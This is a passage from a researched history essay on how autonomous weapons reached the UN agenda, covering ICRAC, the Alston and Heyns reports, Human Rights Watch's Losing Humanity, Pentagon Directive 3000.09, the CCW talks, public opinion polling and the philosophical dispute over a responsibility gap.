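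The claim is fair if the mission was to get governments talking. The founders had asked for a discussion, and less than five years later officials from many countries were debating a subject that had hardly existed in diplomacy in 2009. It is harder to say how much of this was due to ICRAC, because the coalition and a UN investigator had also pressed for the meeting.

Sharkey quoted only two of the five items from 2009, the threshold for war and the ban on autonomous systems. He left out the limits on remotely controlled weapons, the nuclear item and the ban on robot weapons in space. The Geneva meeting had not been called to discuss any of those three. The founders had wanted talks about "an arms control regime". At the meeting, only five states called for a ban, and a US official told the Arms Control Association that it was "premature to consider where the discussions may be leading".

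Dropping the other items meant that governments would have to give up less. Many already owned or wanted armed drones, but few had a stake in fully autonomous weapons, so a ban on fully autonomous weapons alone would be easier to accept. However, most of the Sheffield and Berlin arms control programme left the agenda, and armed drones continued to spread. ICRAC still made a narrower version of the arguments about stability. In its opening statement at the 2015 talks, which one of its members quoted in The New Atlantis (2015), it warned that autonomous weapons would spread quickly, interact unpredictably and contribute to arms races.

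In 2014 ICRAC adopted a new aim, a binding treaty against the research, development and production of fully autonomous weapons. This went further than the founders had in 2009 because it included research, which could cover work like Arkin's. ICRAC remains a small association of specialists in robotics, ethics, law and international security. It continues to press for legal limits at UN meetings, and its website hosts the statements and press reports from its early campaign.

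## 2010–2013: From academic papers to the United Nations agenda

A month before ICRAC's Berlin workshop, Philip Alston took up the academic debate over armed robots in a United Nations report on unlawful killings. Alston, an Australian law professor, was the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions. Special rapporteurs are unpaid independent experts. The Human Rights Council appoints each one to investigate a single subject, and governments are free to ignore their recommendations. Just over three years later, 117 states agreed to hold talks on the weapons.

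### Alston asks for an expert group

Alston's *Interim report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* (A/65/321), dated 23 August 2010, was his last to the General Assembly. About half of it dealt with robots, and a footnote listed works by Arkin, Asaro, Sharkey, Sparrow and Lin's group. Alston wrote that military lawyers, philosophers and roboticists had begun to study these weapons, but human rights organisations had hardly noticed them. He thought this was understandable because most of the information was in military research establishments and specialist journals, few human rights experts could follow the technology, and the subject sounded like science fiction. Another reason, he thought, was that rich countries were developing the machines, while the harm would fall mostly on poorer ones.

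Alston's main example was Sentry Tech, a line of remotely controlled machine guns on watchtowers along Israel's border with Gaza. Sensors found a possible target, and a soldier in a command centre decided whether to shoot. There were plans for a future "closed loop" in which no person would take part. Alston also repeated the common mistake that American law required a third of ground combat vehicles to be unmanned by 2015. Congress had only set this as a goal.

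Alston asked who would be responsible if a robot killed civilians unlawfully: the programmer, the officials who approved the program, the commander, or a soldier who could have intervened and didn't. He set out Arkin's view that engineers could design a system of responsibility, and the opposing view that nobody would clearly be responsible, but did not choose between them. He took a clearer position on a warning from participants in a 2008 meeting at Harvard that unmanned systems did not store information investigators could use, which would let a soldier claim "I'm not responsible — the machine is". Alston replied that states have a legal duty to account for the people they kill, so any unmanned weapon should make investigation easier.

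Alston asked the Secretary-General to convene soldiers, officials, lawyers, philosophers and engineers to draft guidelines. The group was to consider whether lethal force should ever be fully automated, and whether robotic weapons should have to be at least as safe as comparable manned ones, be tested before deployment and record what they do. Alston did not ask for a ban, and he saw no inherent reason why designers could not build machines that comply with the law. That put him closer to Arkin than to the people who signed the Berlin statement a month later. In 2013 his successor had to repeat the request for an expert group.

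### Human Rights Watch examines the governor

Larger organisations took an interest over the next two years. According to Duck of Minerva, a blog on international politics, the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross spoke about autonomous weapons in September 2011. The blog also reports that in April 2012 Article 36 became the first non-governmental organisation to suggest an outright ban. Article 36 is a small British group named after the treaty provision that obliges states to review new weapons. Its managing partner, Richard Moyes, had worked on the campaigns against landmines and cluster munitions. Altmann and colleagues recalled that Human Rights Watch approached ICRAC in February 2012 to ask how its concerns related to the laws of war.

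Human Rights Watch published the 50-page report *Losing Humanity* with the International Human Rights Clinic at Harvard Law School on 19 November 2012. Bonnie Docherty, who worked at both institutions, researched and wrote it with two students, and Sharkey checked the technical content. *Losing Humanity* called on states to prohibit the development, production and use of fully autonomous weapons by treaty and in national law. It also urged states to review, from the start of development, any technology that could lead to such weapons, and roboticists to adopt a professional code of conduct.

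Docherty and her colleagues also counted a weapon as fully autonomous if its human supervisor had no real chance to intervene, for example because he had half a second to overrule it or was watching dozens of aircraft. They classed Phalanx and similar missile defences as "automatic", because these carry out pre-programmed actions in a structured setting, and did not propose to ban them. They admitted that where to draw the line between acceptable and unacceptable autonomy needed further study.

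Their description of Arkin's governor was brief but broadly accurate. They called the governor the "most comprehensive architecture" anyone had proposed for making robots obey the law, but rejected it because they thought the law requires human qualities that no program has.

In the main example given by Docherty and her colleagues, a frightened mother runs after her two children, shouting at them to stop playing with toy guns near a soldier. A human soldier could recognise her fear and the children's game. A robot might see one person running towards it and two armed people. They argued that recognising people's intentions requires understanding their emotions, which a machine without emotions cannot do. They illustrated proportionality with an aircraft that finds an enemy leader in a city. Cars come and go, a school bus may appear, and the leader's importance changes from one week to the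 next. They also imagined a robot sentry that has shot an intruder once and must decide whether he is badly wounded, slightly wounded or pretending.

The sentry is the most troubling of these cases for Arkin, because the robot must read a person's condition correctly before any rule can protect him. The mother is a weaker example, because Arkin's robot does not need to defend itself and could wait or move closer where a nervous soldier might fire. Docherty and her colleagues also went beyond their evidence in claiming that no technical improvement could solve the problem. Software might learn to recognise fear from posture and voice without feeling any. Engineers would have to test whether it could do so reliably enough in a street battle.

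Michael Schmitt, a professor at the US Naval War College whom Human Rights Watch had quoted on the difficulty of judging proportionality, published a legal reply. He distinguished weapons that are unlawful in themselves from lawful weapons that someone could use unlawfully. A robot that cannot tell a farmer from a guerrilla would be illegal to use in a village, but an army might use it legally against tanks in an empty desert. This distinction is a good answer to the claim that existing law rules out every such weapon. It doesn't defeat the case for a new treaty, since states may ban weapons that would be lawful in some places if they expect armies to use them elsewhere.

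Docherty and her colleagues also argued from the Martens Clause, a provision dating from the Hague Conventions. It protects people in situations that no treaty covers, by appeal to "the principles of humanity" and the "dictates of public conscience". As evidence of the public conscience, they cited the Army-funded survey by Moshkina and Arkin, in which more than half of the respondents rejected killing by autonomous robots. Arkin himself opposed a ban. The survey was too unrepresentative to establish what the public thought, and Human Rights Watch itself called the evidence "anecdotal".

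### From Sparrow's argument to a legal one

The chapter on accountability quoted Sparrow on why it would be unfair to blame the programmers unless they had been negligent. It considered the same candidates as he had, added the manufacturer, and gave mostly legal reasons for rejecting each:

| Who might answer for the crime | Objection by Human Rights Watch |
|---|---|
| Commander | Liable for recklessly using a robot he knew to be dangerous, but otherwise unable to foresee the crime or reprogram the robot in time to stop it |
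| Programmer | Unable to predict every decision, and guilty of a war crime only if he intended it |
| Manufacturer | Seldom punished for how armies use its weapons, and hard for poor or displaced victims to sue in a foreign court |
| Robot | Not deterred by the threat of punishment, and reprogramming it would hardly satisfy the victims |

Sparrow's main concern had been what an army owes the enemy soldiers it kills. Docherty and her colleagues wanted someone to be accountable because punishment deters future crimes and gives civilian victims some justice. Their argument is easier for diplomats to use, since it does not depend on a theory of respect or on whether a machine can suffer. But changes to the law could answer part of it, for example by making states pay compensation without proof of fault.

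They also argued that punishing people would not change how robots behave. That seems wrong, because programmers and officers who expected to be punished would test their robots more carefully. They ignored Arkin's proposal that an operator accept responsibility before each mission, the part of his design that most directly addressed their concern.

### The Pentagon's directive

On 21 November 2012, two days after *Losing Humanity* appeared, the US Defense Department issued Directive 3000.09, "Autonomy in Weapon Systems". Ashton Carter, the deputy defence secretary, signed it. It binds the department's staff but is not a statute or a treaty, and the department can revise it, as it did in 2023.

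The directive defined an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. This included weapons that a person supervises and can stop. It defined a semi-autonomous weapon as one that engages only individual targets or "specific target groups" that a person has selected, such as a missile that homes in on a tank the crew has chosen. Both kinds had to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

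The rules then depended on what the weapon was for. Some weapons could go through the department's ordinary approval process:

- semi-autonomous weapons
- supervised autonomous weapons that protect crewed ships, vehicles and bases from sudden or overwhelming attacks, provided that they do not select people as targets
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-physical force against equipment, such as radar jammers.

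Any other weapon needed the approval of two under secretaries of defence and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, once before formal development and again before the military fielded it. These officials had to check that the weapon had passed realistic tests, that its operators could understand it, and that lawyers had reviewed it. In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary could waive these requirements, except for the legal review.

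One provision covered lost radio links, which Sparrow had expected to push armies towards autonomy. An unmanned aircraft with semi-autonomous weapons was not to choose new targets for itself if it lost contact with its operator. The legal review also met part of what Human Rights Watch wanted. *Losing Humanity* had criticised military lawyers for reportedly seeing no need to review the armed Predator because they had already approved the aircraft and its Hellfire missile separately.

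People who wanted limits on the weapons disagreed about whether to welcome the directive. Alston's successor, Christof Heyns, a South African law professor, called it "a form of moratorium" and an important example of self-regulation. In *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions*, Heyns (2013) reasoned that the department had banned developing and fielding autonomous weapons unless certain procedures were followed, and he hoped other countries would adopt moratoria too. Altmann and colleagues, by contrast, described the directive as one "for the development of autonomous robot weapons".

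The directive was closer to an approval procedure than a moratorium, because it explained how to get permission straight away instead of halting work until something changed. It permanently ruled out no type of weapon, although requiring three senior signatures would discourage officials with a weak case. "Appropriate" had no fixed meaning, so a general could say that he had exercised appropriate judgment by deciding when and where to launch a weapon that then chose its own targets. The definition of a semi-autonomous weapon was also open to argument. The maker of a munition like LOCAAS might claim that an officer who told it to attack any tank in a valley had selected a "specific target group". The directive came close to what Anderson and Waxman had recommended that year, which was to set standards early and review weapons case by case instead of banning them.

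Both sides of the debate shared a vocabulary. Heyns noted that the Defense Department and Human Rights Watch endorsed much the same definition of the weapons, although the department was setting terms for building them and Human Rights Watch wanted to ban them.

### The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots

In October 2012, a month before *Losing Humanity* came out, Human Rights Watch met in New York with ICRAC, Article 36, the Dutch peace organisation IKV Pax Christi, the Nobel Women's Initiative and Pugwash. They formed a coalition to campaign for a treaty banning the development, production and use of fully autonomous weapons. Jody Williams, who chaired the Nobel Women's Initiative and had shared the 1997 Nobel Peace Prize for the campaign against landmines, had encouraged Human Rights Watch to take up the subject. The coalition publicly launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots at the British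 Parliament on 23 April 2013, with Human Rights Watch as coordinator.

The Campaign demanded only one of the five items on ICRAC's 2009 list, the ban on autonomous weapons. Anyone who learned of the issue through the Campaign could easily assume that a ban had always been ICRAC's only aim, and Heyns wrote in a footnote that ICRAC "was formed to promote such a ban".

Steve Goose, who directed Human Rights Watch's arms division and had edited *Losing Humanity*, wrote in *The Need for a Preemptive Prohibition on Fully Autonomous Weapons* that before the end of 2012 the subject had been largely unknown outside a small community of soldiers, scientists, ethicists and lawyers. One explanation for the campaign's success is that Human Rights Watch, unlike ICRAC, had staff who lobbied governments for a living.

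### Heyns calls for a pause

Heyns's report to the Human Rights Council (A/HRC/23/47, 9 April 2013) drew on nearly everyone in the academic dispute. He cited Arkin's governor and his argument that robots need not kill out of fear, Asaro on human judgement, Sharkey on sensors, Sparrow on responsibility, and Anderson and Waxman's defence of regulation. He called the weapons "lethal autonomous robotics", or LARs.

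Heyns was more open than Human Rights Watch to the idea that robots could comply with the law. A robot, he wrote, could approach an unknown person and hold its fire until that person shot, and it would not rape or take revenge. If robots complied with the law better than soldiers, armies might even have a duty to use them. He expected compliance to depend on the setting. A weapon that only returned fire on a traditional battlefield might comply, but one that had to tell a civilian carrying a large piece of metal from a fighter in ordinary clothes might not. He put the burden of proof on whoever wanted to deploy the weapons.

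Heyns adopted Sparrow's conclusion about responsibility but not his main premise. Citing Sparrow's 2007 paper, he wrote that if the nature of a weapon makes responsibility for its consequences impossible, using it should count as unethical and unlawful. In Sparrow's argument, the officer could not be blamed because the robot made the decision itself, but Heyns said that autonomy in robots meant nothing like free will or moral agency. He expected a "responsibility vacuum" because many people would build such a weapon, none would understand how all its parts interacted, and commanders might not understand the programming well enough to deserve criminal punishment. This concern with complexity and limited knowledge was closer to the problem Matthias had described.

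Complexity is also easier to deal with than agency, and Heyns listed some remedies. Citing Arkin, he suggested that armies could assign responsibility before each mission. They could also install recorders and review the footage after every killing. Lawmakers could divide responsibility among several people, change the rules on commanders' liability, or rely more on the responsibility of states. Heyns therefore thought governments might avoid the vacuum, although he wrote more bluntly in his summary that the weapons might be unacceptable because "no adequate system of legal accountability can be devised".

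Heyns gave more weight to another argument, which he called "an overriding consideration". Even if robots obeyed the law and saved lives overall, it might be inherently wrong for a machine to decide whom to kill, enemy fighters included. He believed that a human being has to make that decision and bear the moral cost of each death. Anyone who argues this has to explain why the officer who launches the robot does not bear that cost, as Sparrow recognised when he compared robots with cruise missiles. Heyns partly answered by pointing out that human soldiers sometimes do more than the law requires. If armies replaced them with machines that met the minimum legal standard but could never exceed it, the occasional acts of mercy in war would disappear.

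Heyns also raised concerns that debates about the laws of war tend to leave out. Governments could use armed robots against demonstrators or in a "war" on drugs, where human rights law sets stricter limits on killing. Robots would not stage a coup or refuse to fire on a crowd. Supporters often compare using robots with sending troops, but Heyns wrote that where voters would not accept an invasion, the real alternative may be to use no force at all. A population under attack from machines, with no enemy soldiers within reach, might retaliate against the other side's civilians.

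His main recommendation was that the Council call on every state to declare a national moratorium on at least the testing, production, assembly, transfer, acquisition, deployment and use of LARs until states had agreed on an international framework. He also asked for a high-level panel of experts to report within a year. Unlike the ban that Human Rights Watch wanted, the moratorium would end once there was a framework, which might permit some of the weapons, and it did not mention research, so a laboratory like Arkin's could have carried on. This helps to explain why Arkin could support a moratorium that year while opposing a ban.

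### The debate in the Human Rights Council

Heyns presented his findings in Geneva at the end of May 2013. According to Article 36's *States discuss UN expert report on 'lethal autonomous robotics'*, the discussion on 30 May was the first among states about fully autonomous weapons in any international forum. Heyns warned of "mechanical slaughter" and called for a "collective pause".

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *UN report on lethal autonomous robotics* urged all countries to adopt the moratoria and explain their policies publicly. Human Rights Watch welcomed Heyns's report in a letter to Eileen Donahoe, the American ambassador to the Council, and went further by asking for a treaty ban.

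About twenty governments spoke. Few had a policy on the subject, and most welcomed the discussion without committing themselves to one. Pakistan, where American drones were killing people at the time, called for a ban. Britain opposed both a ban and a moratorium because it considered existing law sufficient, but said it had no plans to build such weapons. Some delegations thought the subject belonged in a forum that dealt with weapons. The Council did not call for moratoria or set up the panel.

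The debate still had effects elsewhere. University of Pretoria's *Prof Christof Heyns placed the issue of autonomous weapon systems* reported that the House of Commons discussed autonomous weapons less than a month later, and that the European Parliament adopted a resolution. Thompson Chengeta, one of Heyns's doctoral students, considered the international response immediate and comprehensive. That assessment is generous, because governments were willing to talk but none had adopted the moratorium Heyns asked for.

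In October 2013 ICRAC published a call by more than 270 computer scientists, engineers and roboticists from 37 countries for a ban on developing and deploying weapons that decide to use force without human control. The signatories argued that there was no clear scientific evidence that robots could identify targets accurately, understand a situation or judge proportionality, or would be able to in the foreseeable future. They also warned that nobody could predict how complex programs from opposing armies would interact. These were mostly Sharkey's and Altmann's arguments, but now several hundred people who understood the technology supported them. This mattered because defenders of the weapons could dismiss lawyers and philosophers as ignorant of engineering.

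### Why the talks moved to the weapons convention

On 15 November 2013 the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) agreed to hold a four-day meeting of experts the following May. Human Rights Watch's *Shaking the Foundations* counted 117 member states. France, which chaired the annual meeting, had drafted the mandate, which authorised an informal discussion of questions about "lethal autonomous weapons systems", after which the chair would write a report in his own name. The decision did not mention a treaty, a moratorium or any other outcome.

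The convention suited the subject. States adopted it in 1980 to restrict weapons that cause excessive injury or strike indiscriminately, and they can add a protocol for each new type of weapon. In 1995 they used it to prohibit lasers designed to blind people permanently, before any army had used them in war, so campaigners could cite a precedent for banning a weapon in advance. The convention's members included the United States, Russia, China, Israel and South Korea, the countries most likely to build lethal robots. Diplomats who worked on it knew the laws of war and could bring military experts. Many governments also did not want a human rights body to discuss their arsenals.

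Moving the talks there also changed what governments would discuss. The convention covers armed conflict, so Heyns's concerns about police forces and repressive governments received less attention than they might have in the Human Rights Council. The convention's humanitarian purpose suited the arguments about civilians in *Losing Humanity* better than Altmann's worry that robots near a border could start a war by accident.

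The CCW decides by consensus, so a proposal fails if even one member formally objects. This helped to start the talks, because governments that planned to build autonomous weapons could attend without the risk of being outvoted, but it also allowed any of them to block a treaty. The campaigners knew this from experience. In 1996 the CCW's members agreed only to tighten the rules on landmines, so governments that wanted a full ban negotiated one elsewhere and signed it in 1997. A similar group completed a treaty banning cluster munitions in 2008, and in 2011 the CCW failed to agree on a weaker version. Major military powers, including the United States, Russia and China, stayed out of both bans.

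The campaigners therefore had to choose between a forum where the main military powers took part but could veto any result, and a separate treaty that those powers would probably refuse to sign. In 2013 they chose the forum. Its mandate covered a single meeting, and as Sharkey pointed out when that meeting ended, the members would have to reach consensus again before the talks could continue.

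## Why killer robots became the part of machine ethics that states took up

By 2013 machine ethicists had written programs that gave advice on medical dilemmas, planned robots to care for elderly people, and argued over what would make a machine a moral agent. None of this led to treaty talks, but the dispute over armed robots did. An explanation has to show why states took up weapons rather than care robots, and why 117 states agreed in November 2013 to discuss autonomous weapons when diplomats had hardly discussed them in 2009.

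### Written rules and a military sponsor

Written rules may partly explain why states took up killer robots rather than care robots. The laws of war gave Arkin rules to encode and Human Rights Watch a standard to argue from. Care work has no code as complete, although medicine has detailed rules on matters such as consent and confidentiality. It probably matters more that the main laws of war are treaties. A government can regulate care robots by itself, through its laws on medical devices or product safety. To change the laws of war, it has to negotiate with other governments, and it has a reason to, because their weapons may one day be used against its own people.

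Armies also had money for research and might one day use the results. Military grants kept laboratories like Arkin's working on the problem, and critics could object to the plans in the Pentagon's roadmaps. But in World Politics Review's *The Politics of Advocacy*, Charli Carpenter, a political scientist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, asked why humanitarian groups had set out to ban weapons that did not yet exist and that the public barely knew about. They could have chosen depleted uranium shells, which critics blame for the ill health of thousands of people, or drones, which the public already cared about.

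Neither explanation fits the timing. The treaties were decades old, and the Army had been paying Arkin since 2006.

### Precedents that fitted badly

An existing forum makes talks easier to start once somebody wants them, but it doesn't by itself explain why states took up killer robots and not medical ones. Diplomats already had the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), under which states had banned blinding lasers in 1995. Health ministries had forums too, and UNESCO's members adopted a declaration on bioethics in 2005, but no negotiations on medical robots followed.

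Weapons also had a record of successful bans. Human Rights Watch's *The Growing International Movement Against Killer Robots* (2017) lists six banned weapons: poison gas, biological weapons, chemical weapons, blinding lasers, antipersonnel landmines and cluster munitions. It credits civil society with driving the last three bans. *How (not) to stop the killer robots* (Rosert and Sauer, 2020), which compares the campaigns against lasers, landmines and autonomous weapons, gives civil society less credit for the laser ban. Sweden and Switzerland began the effort against lasers in 1986. The International Committee of the Red Cross took it up in 1989 and held four meetings of experts, relying on medical and legal evidence instead of public shaming. The United States opposed the effort at first but became a leading supporter.

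Rosert and Sauer, the second of whom belongs to ICRAC, thought that campaigners had copied these successes too closely. Opponents of landmines could show photographs of people who had lost limbs and figures from field hospitals, and everybody could imagine being blinded by a laser. Autonomous weapons had no known victims and would cause no characteristic wound. From the outside, an autonomous aircraft may look exactly like a remotely controlled one. Engineers can also add autonomy to almost any weapon, which makes it hard to say what a ban would cover. Even opponents admitted that some uses might be lawful.

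The precedents explain why experienced campaigners thought a ban was possible and why diplomats knew what to do with the proposal. But they were all in place by 2008, when states completed the treaty on cluster munitions, so they do not explain why ICRAC got so little response in its first years.

### How leading organisations choose their causes

Carpenter had been studying that lack of response while it lasted. In *Vetting the Advocacy Agenda* (Carpenter, 2011), an article in the journal *International Organization*, she asked why campaigners attack some weapons and ignore others that seem just as bad. She compared four cases:

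| Weapon | In use at the time | Leading organisations campaigned | Outcome by 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antipersonnel landmines | Widely | Yes | Banned in 1997 |
| Blinding lasers | Hardly at all | Yes | Banned in 1995 |
| Depleted uranium | Yes | No | No ban |
| Autonomous weapons | Hardly at all | No | No ban |

The support of leading organisations predicted the outcome, but whether armies were using a weapon did not. Carpenter argued that the best-connected organisations in a network, which political scientists call gatekeepers, largely decide what it campaigns about. For weapons, the gatekeepers were Human Rights Watch and the International Committee of the Red Cross, and smaller groups rarely made much progress without their support.

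Four cases are too few to establish this. Gatekeepers may prefer causes they expect to win, in which case their support would partly reflect a cause's prospects rather than improve them. Scientists also dispute how much harm depleted uranium does, which gives organisations a reason unrelated to networks to avoid the issue. Carpenter later held focus groups with people who worked on such issues. She reported that when they assessed particular causes, they most consistently mentioned features of the cause itself and relations between the organisations in their network. A reviewer of her 2014 book, *"Lost" Causes*, for E-International Relations took her to be arguing that merit does not decide which issues become international norms. The focus groups suggest a milder conclusion, since practitioners did consider the issue itself, but from the perspective of the organisations they worked with.

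Autonomous weapons then became an unplanned test of Carpenter's argument. According to the ICRC's *Autonomous weapon systems*, the Red Cross committee raised concerns in a 2011 report and asked states to consider the legal, ethical and social questions before deploying such weapons. Human Rights Watch called for a ban in November 2012. Within a month, nine well-known organisations had joined the steering committee of a new campaign, and 30 organisations sent people to a conference in London the following April. On the day Human Rights Watch published its report, Carpenter wrote on Duck of Minerva that her 2011 article was now "substantively out of date" but still right in theory. Because she had followed the case since 2007, before anyone knew how it would turn out, it is better evidence than a success story reconstructed afterwards.

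Her theory explains why other groups followed Human Rights Watch better than it explains why Human Rights Watch changed its mind. Veterans of the earlier campaigns, such as Jody Williams and Richard Moyes, may partly explain that change. With the cluster munitions treaty finished, they had experience, contacts and time for a new cause, whereas there was no similar network to campaign about care robots.

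Human Rights Watch also narrowed the argument. Carpenter noted that earlier critics had confused autonomous weapons with drones, and had variously argued that robots could not identify civilians, that they made war more likely, and that people had a right not to be killed by a machine's decision. Human Rights Watch distinguished the weapons from drones and concentrated on protecting civilians, the subject most likely to interest humanitarian lawyers and armed forces.

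A reader replied beneath Carpenter's post that the argument about civilians was a weak foundation. It would fail if machines learned to tell civilians from soldiers, whereas the objection to letting machines decide who dies would remain. Carpenter answered that campaigners often choose the part of an argument that will work on a particular audience, and that Human Rights Watch's mandate tied it to human rights and humanitarian law. Both had a point. The argument about civilians helped bring governments into talks, but eight years later Rosert and Sauer advised the campaign to move away from it and argue from human dignity, for much the same reason the reader had given.

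### The name

"Killer robots" fits in a headline more easily than "lethal autonomous weapons systems", and picture editors could illustrate it with a still from *The Terminator*. Critics accused the campaign of frightening people with the phrase. Carpenter tested the charge in a survey of 1,000 Americans in May 2013. Half of them read about "robotic weapons" and half about "lethal robots". In a second question, she called the campaign either "the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots" or a campaign to ban "fully autonomous weapons". The wording made almost no difference, and she concluded on the blog Duck of Minerva that people feared the machines themselves rather than the label.

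With about 500 people in each group, a difference of up to roughly seven percentage points could have been due to chance, so the survey rules out only a large effect. Both versions of the first question also described machines making "targeting and firing decisions without a human in the loop", which may have alarmed people by itself. Millar and Moon (2015), in *How to Engage the Public on the Ethics and Governance*, warned that emotional examples and human-like descriptions of robots can bias such polls.

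Campaigners told Carpenter that they had chosen the name mainly to interest the media, and she thought it had worked. Rosert and Sauer called it a "double-edged sword" because it makes the danger vivid but also makes it sound like science fiction, so opponents of a ban could call the talks premature. In the 1970s, negotiators had similarly classed blinding lasers as future weapons and given priority to napalm, which was already being used on people.

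### What the public thought

Carpenter's full results appear in *US Public Opinion on Autonomous Weapons* (Carpenter, 2013). Of the 1,000 respondents, 55 per cent opposed the trend towards completely autonomous weapons, 26 per cent favoured it and 18 per cent were unsure. Strong opponents made up 39 per cent of all respondents. Fifty-three per cent supported a campaign for a treaty requiring human involvement in every decision to kill, and 19 per cent opposed one. When Carpenter asked respondents to explain their answers, many who were unsure wrote that they leaned against the weapons.

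Supporters mostly hoped to save American soldiers' lives. Almost nobody thought that robots might commit fewer war crimes against foreigners, according to Carpenter's analysis for Good Authority, so Arkin's main argument had hardly reached the public. She also reported, on Duck of Minerva, that opposition was strongest among serving troops. That finding deserves little weight, because a sample of 1,000 that matched the population would have included only about six of these troops. Fewer than one American adult in a hundred was on active duty.

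Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, thought the question was too abstract. For *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate* (Horowitz, 2016), he gave different respondents different scenarios. Support rose when people read that other countries were developing the weapons or that using them would protect American troops. *Public Attitude Toward Autonomous Weapons Systems*, a Colgate Maroon-News article on one of his lectures, reported the same conditions. Carpenter criticised his approach in *How not to measure the public conscience* (Duck of Minerva, 2016). Horowitz replied in *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (Horowitz, 2016), where he called her survey "path-breaking".

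The disagreement was partly about what counts as the "public conscience" in the Martens Clause. Someone can think a weapon is wrong and still want their country to have it if an enemy does, as many people do with nuclear weapons. Horowitz's results are therefore a good guide to how long opposition would last in an arms race, but a poorer one to what people think is right.

Later polling supports him on the effect of rivals. When Gallup asked Americans in 2025 about developing autonomous weapons that use AI, 48 per cent were opposed and 39 per cent were in favour. Support rose to 53 per cent when Gallup asked about a case in which other countries had developed them first. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots paid for an Ipsos survey in December 2018 that found 61 per cent opposed and 22 per cent in favour across 26 countries (Human Rights Watch 2019). Among the five weapon-developing countries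 that Amnesty International singled out, opposition ranged from 52 per cent in the United States to 74 per cent in South Korea.

The most recent international survey supports the campaign less strongly. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports the results of a survey that Ipsos conducted in January 2026 with 9,000 people in nine countries, including China, Germany and the United States. Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1 ("not at all appropriate") to 7 ("completely appropriate"). In every country, a system that destroys enemy units without human intervention received the lowest rating, but its average fell below the midpoint of 4 only in Britain, where it was 3.89.

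This does not prove that opinion has softened since 2018. The new question described a "defense system" attacking enemy units on a battlefield, which sounds milder than a weapon that chooses whom to kill. The researchers expected an offensive weapon to meet stronger moral objections. The war in Ukraine may also have made people more tolerant of such weapons, but the two surveys differ too much to separate these effects.

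Public opinion cannot have started the campaign, because most people had barely heard of the subject when Carpenter surveyed them a month after its launch. It later became useful as evidence for lawyers who relied on the Martens Clause. By 2014 Carpenter was taking part in the events she studied. As she explained on Duck of Minerva, she took her data to the first Geneva talks that year as part of Article 36's delegation.

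### How much states took from machine ethics

If governments had taken up machine ethics itself, they would have discussed what moral rules a robot must contain and how to test them. The computer scientist Thomas Hellström came close to proposing this in ICRAC's 2013 special issue. He recommended control systems based on the laws of war and suggested that states might one day amend those laws to add requirements for robots' behavior. Surprisingly for advocates of a ban, Altmann and colleagues, who founded ICRAC, wrote that they "eagerly anticipate" such an amendment.

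Governments mostly focused on human control of weapons rather than on building moral machines. Rosert and Sauer describe how the early talk of machine cognition and free will gave way to practical questions about what people must do at each stage of an attack. Diplomats came to define autonomy by function, as the Pentagon had in 2012, and Article 36 proposed "meaningful human control" as the standard. This language concerns officers and operators, and understanding it doesn't require the concept of an artificial moral agent. Even Wallach and Allen, who had written a book on building moral machines, thought ethical military robots would be harder to build than their advocates admitted. They preferred that machines never initiate lethal force.

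In *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Dumouchel, 2021), Paul Dumouchel, a philosopher at Ritsumeikan University in Kyoto, argued that people should look for responsibility "among humans, and among humans only", because the weapons are tools that some people use against others. On this view, governments never needed to answer whether a robot could be moral.

Machine ethics still had some influence, mostly as a position to argue against. Human Rights Watch and Heyns both responded to Arkin's proposals, and critics had to say whether they would still object if his predictions turned out to be right. But governments were interested in the weapons, and they would probably have discussed limits on them even if nobody had tried to program machines to act ethically.

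### Decision-support software

Some critics think the image of the killer robot drew attention away from military systems already in use. Jungherr and colleagues call fully autonomous lethal systems an "edge case" among military uses of AI, which include software that analyses intelligence, suggests targets or proposes plans of attack for a person to approve. They cite reports that the United States used AI to select targets for its 2026 air strikes on Iran, and reports of civilian deaths in that campaign. Dumouchel thought that a ban aimed at future "fully" autonomous weapons risked leaving weapons already in service unregulated. One example is the Israeli Harpy, a munition that searches for enemy radars and attacks them by itself.

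The survey gives some evidence for the worry about decision support. Jungherr and colleagues asked people whether machines should ever make life-and-death decisions. Those who objected on principle were less willing to accept the fully autonomous system (a standardised coefficient of −0.17), but their objection made almost no difference across all six uses together (−0.02). A general belief that AI benefits society was a far better predictor (0.63). The moral objection that campaigners had encouraged did not carry over to most of the software that armies now use every day.

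The early debate was broader than this criticism suggests, and so is the idea of meaningful human control that came out of it. Sparrow's example of the fighter pilot who relies on a computer's classification was already about decision support. Carpenter observed in 2014 that asking about meaningful human control also raises questions about existing weapons, such as munitions triggered by their own sensors. The same standard can apply to an officer who approves targets from a computer's list. However, a treaty that prohibited only weapons with no person involved would not cover that officer's software, so the criticism applies more strongly to the Campaign's original demand for a ban than to a general requirement of human control.

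## 2011–2026: Is there really a responsibility gap?

Heyns and Human Rights Watch brought Sparrow's conclusion into diplomacy while philosophers continued to dispute his premises. Critics have argued that someone need not always answer for deaths in war, that an aircraft could not make its own decisions, and that someone could fairly be blamed if it bombed surrendering soldiers. Several of these replies work well against Matthias's argument from unpredictability but less well against Sparrow's, which depends on the machine's agency.

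### Accepting blame in advance

Champagne and Tonkens (2013), in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, accepted most of Sparrow's argument. They agreed that someone must answer for the massacre, that blaming the programmers would be unfair, and that blaming a machine that cannot suffer would be pointless. They also agreed that an army could not fairly assign the blame to an officer, but they thought an officer could fairly volunteer to accept it. Before any robots went to war, a general or a president could give a "blank check", agreeing to accept blame and punishment for whatever the robots did. If nobody would agree to this, they thought the army should not send the robots.

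The person who signs need not have caused the killing in any other way. Champagne and Tonkens argued that people can create a relation simply by agreeing on it, as English speakers do when they let the word "chair" stand for chairs. Blaming someone for a crime she did not cause is normally scapegoating, but they thought informed consent removed the injustice. The consent has to be free, so if a superior forces an officer to sign, the superior probably takes the blame. The signer would also get the credit when the robots behaved well. They cited the precedent of a ship's captain, who accepts blame for the crew's conduct as part of the job.

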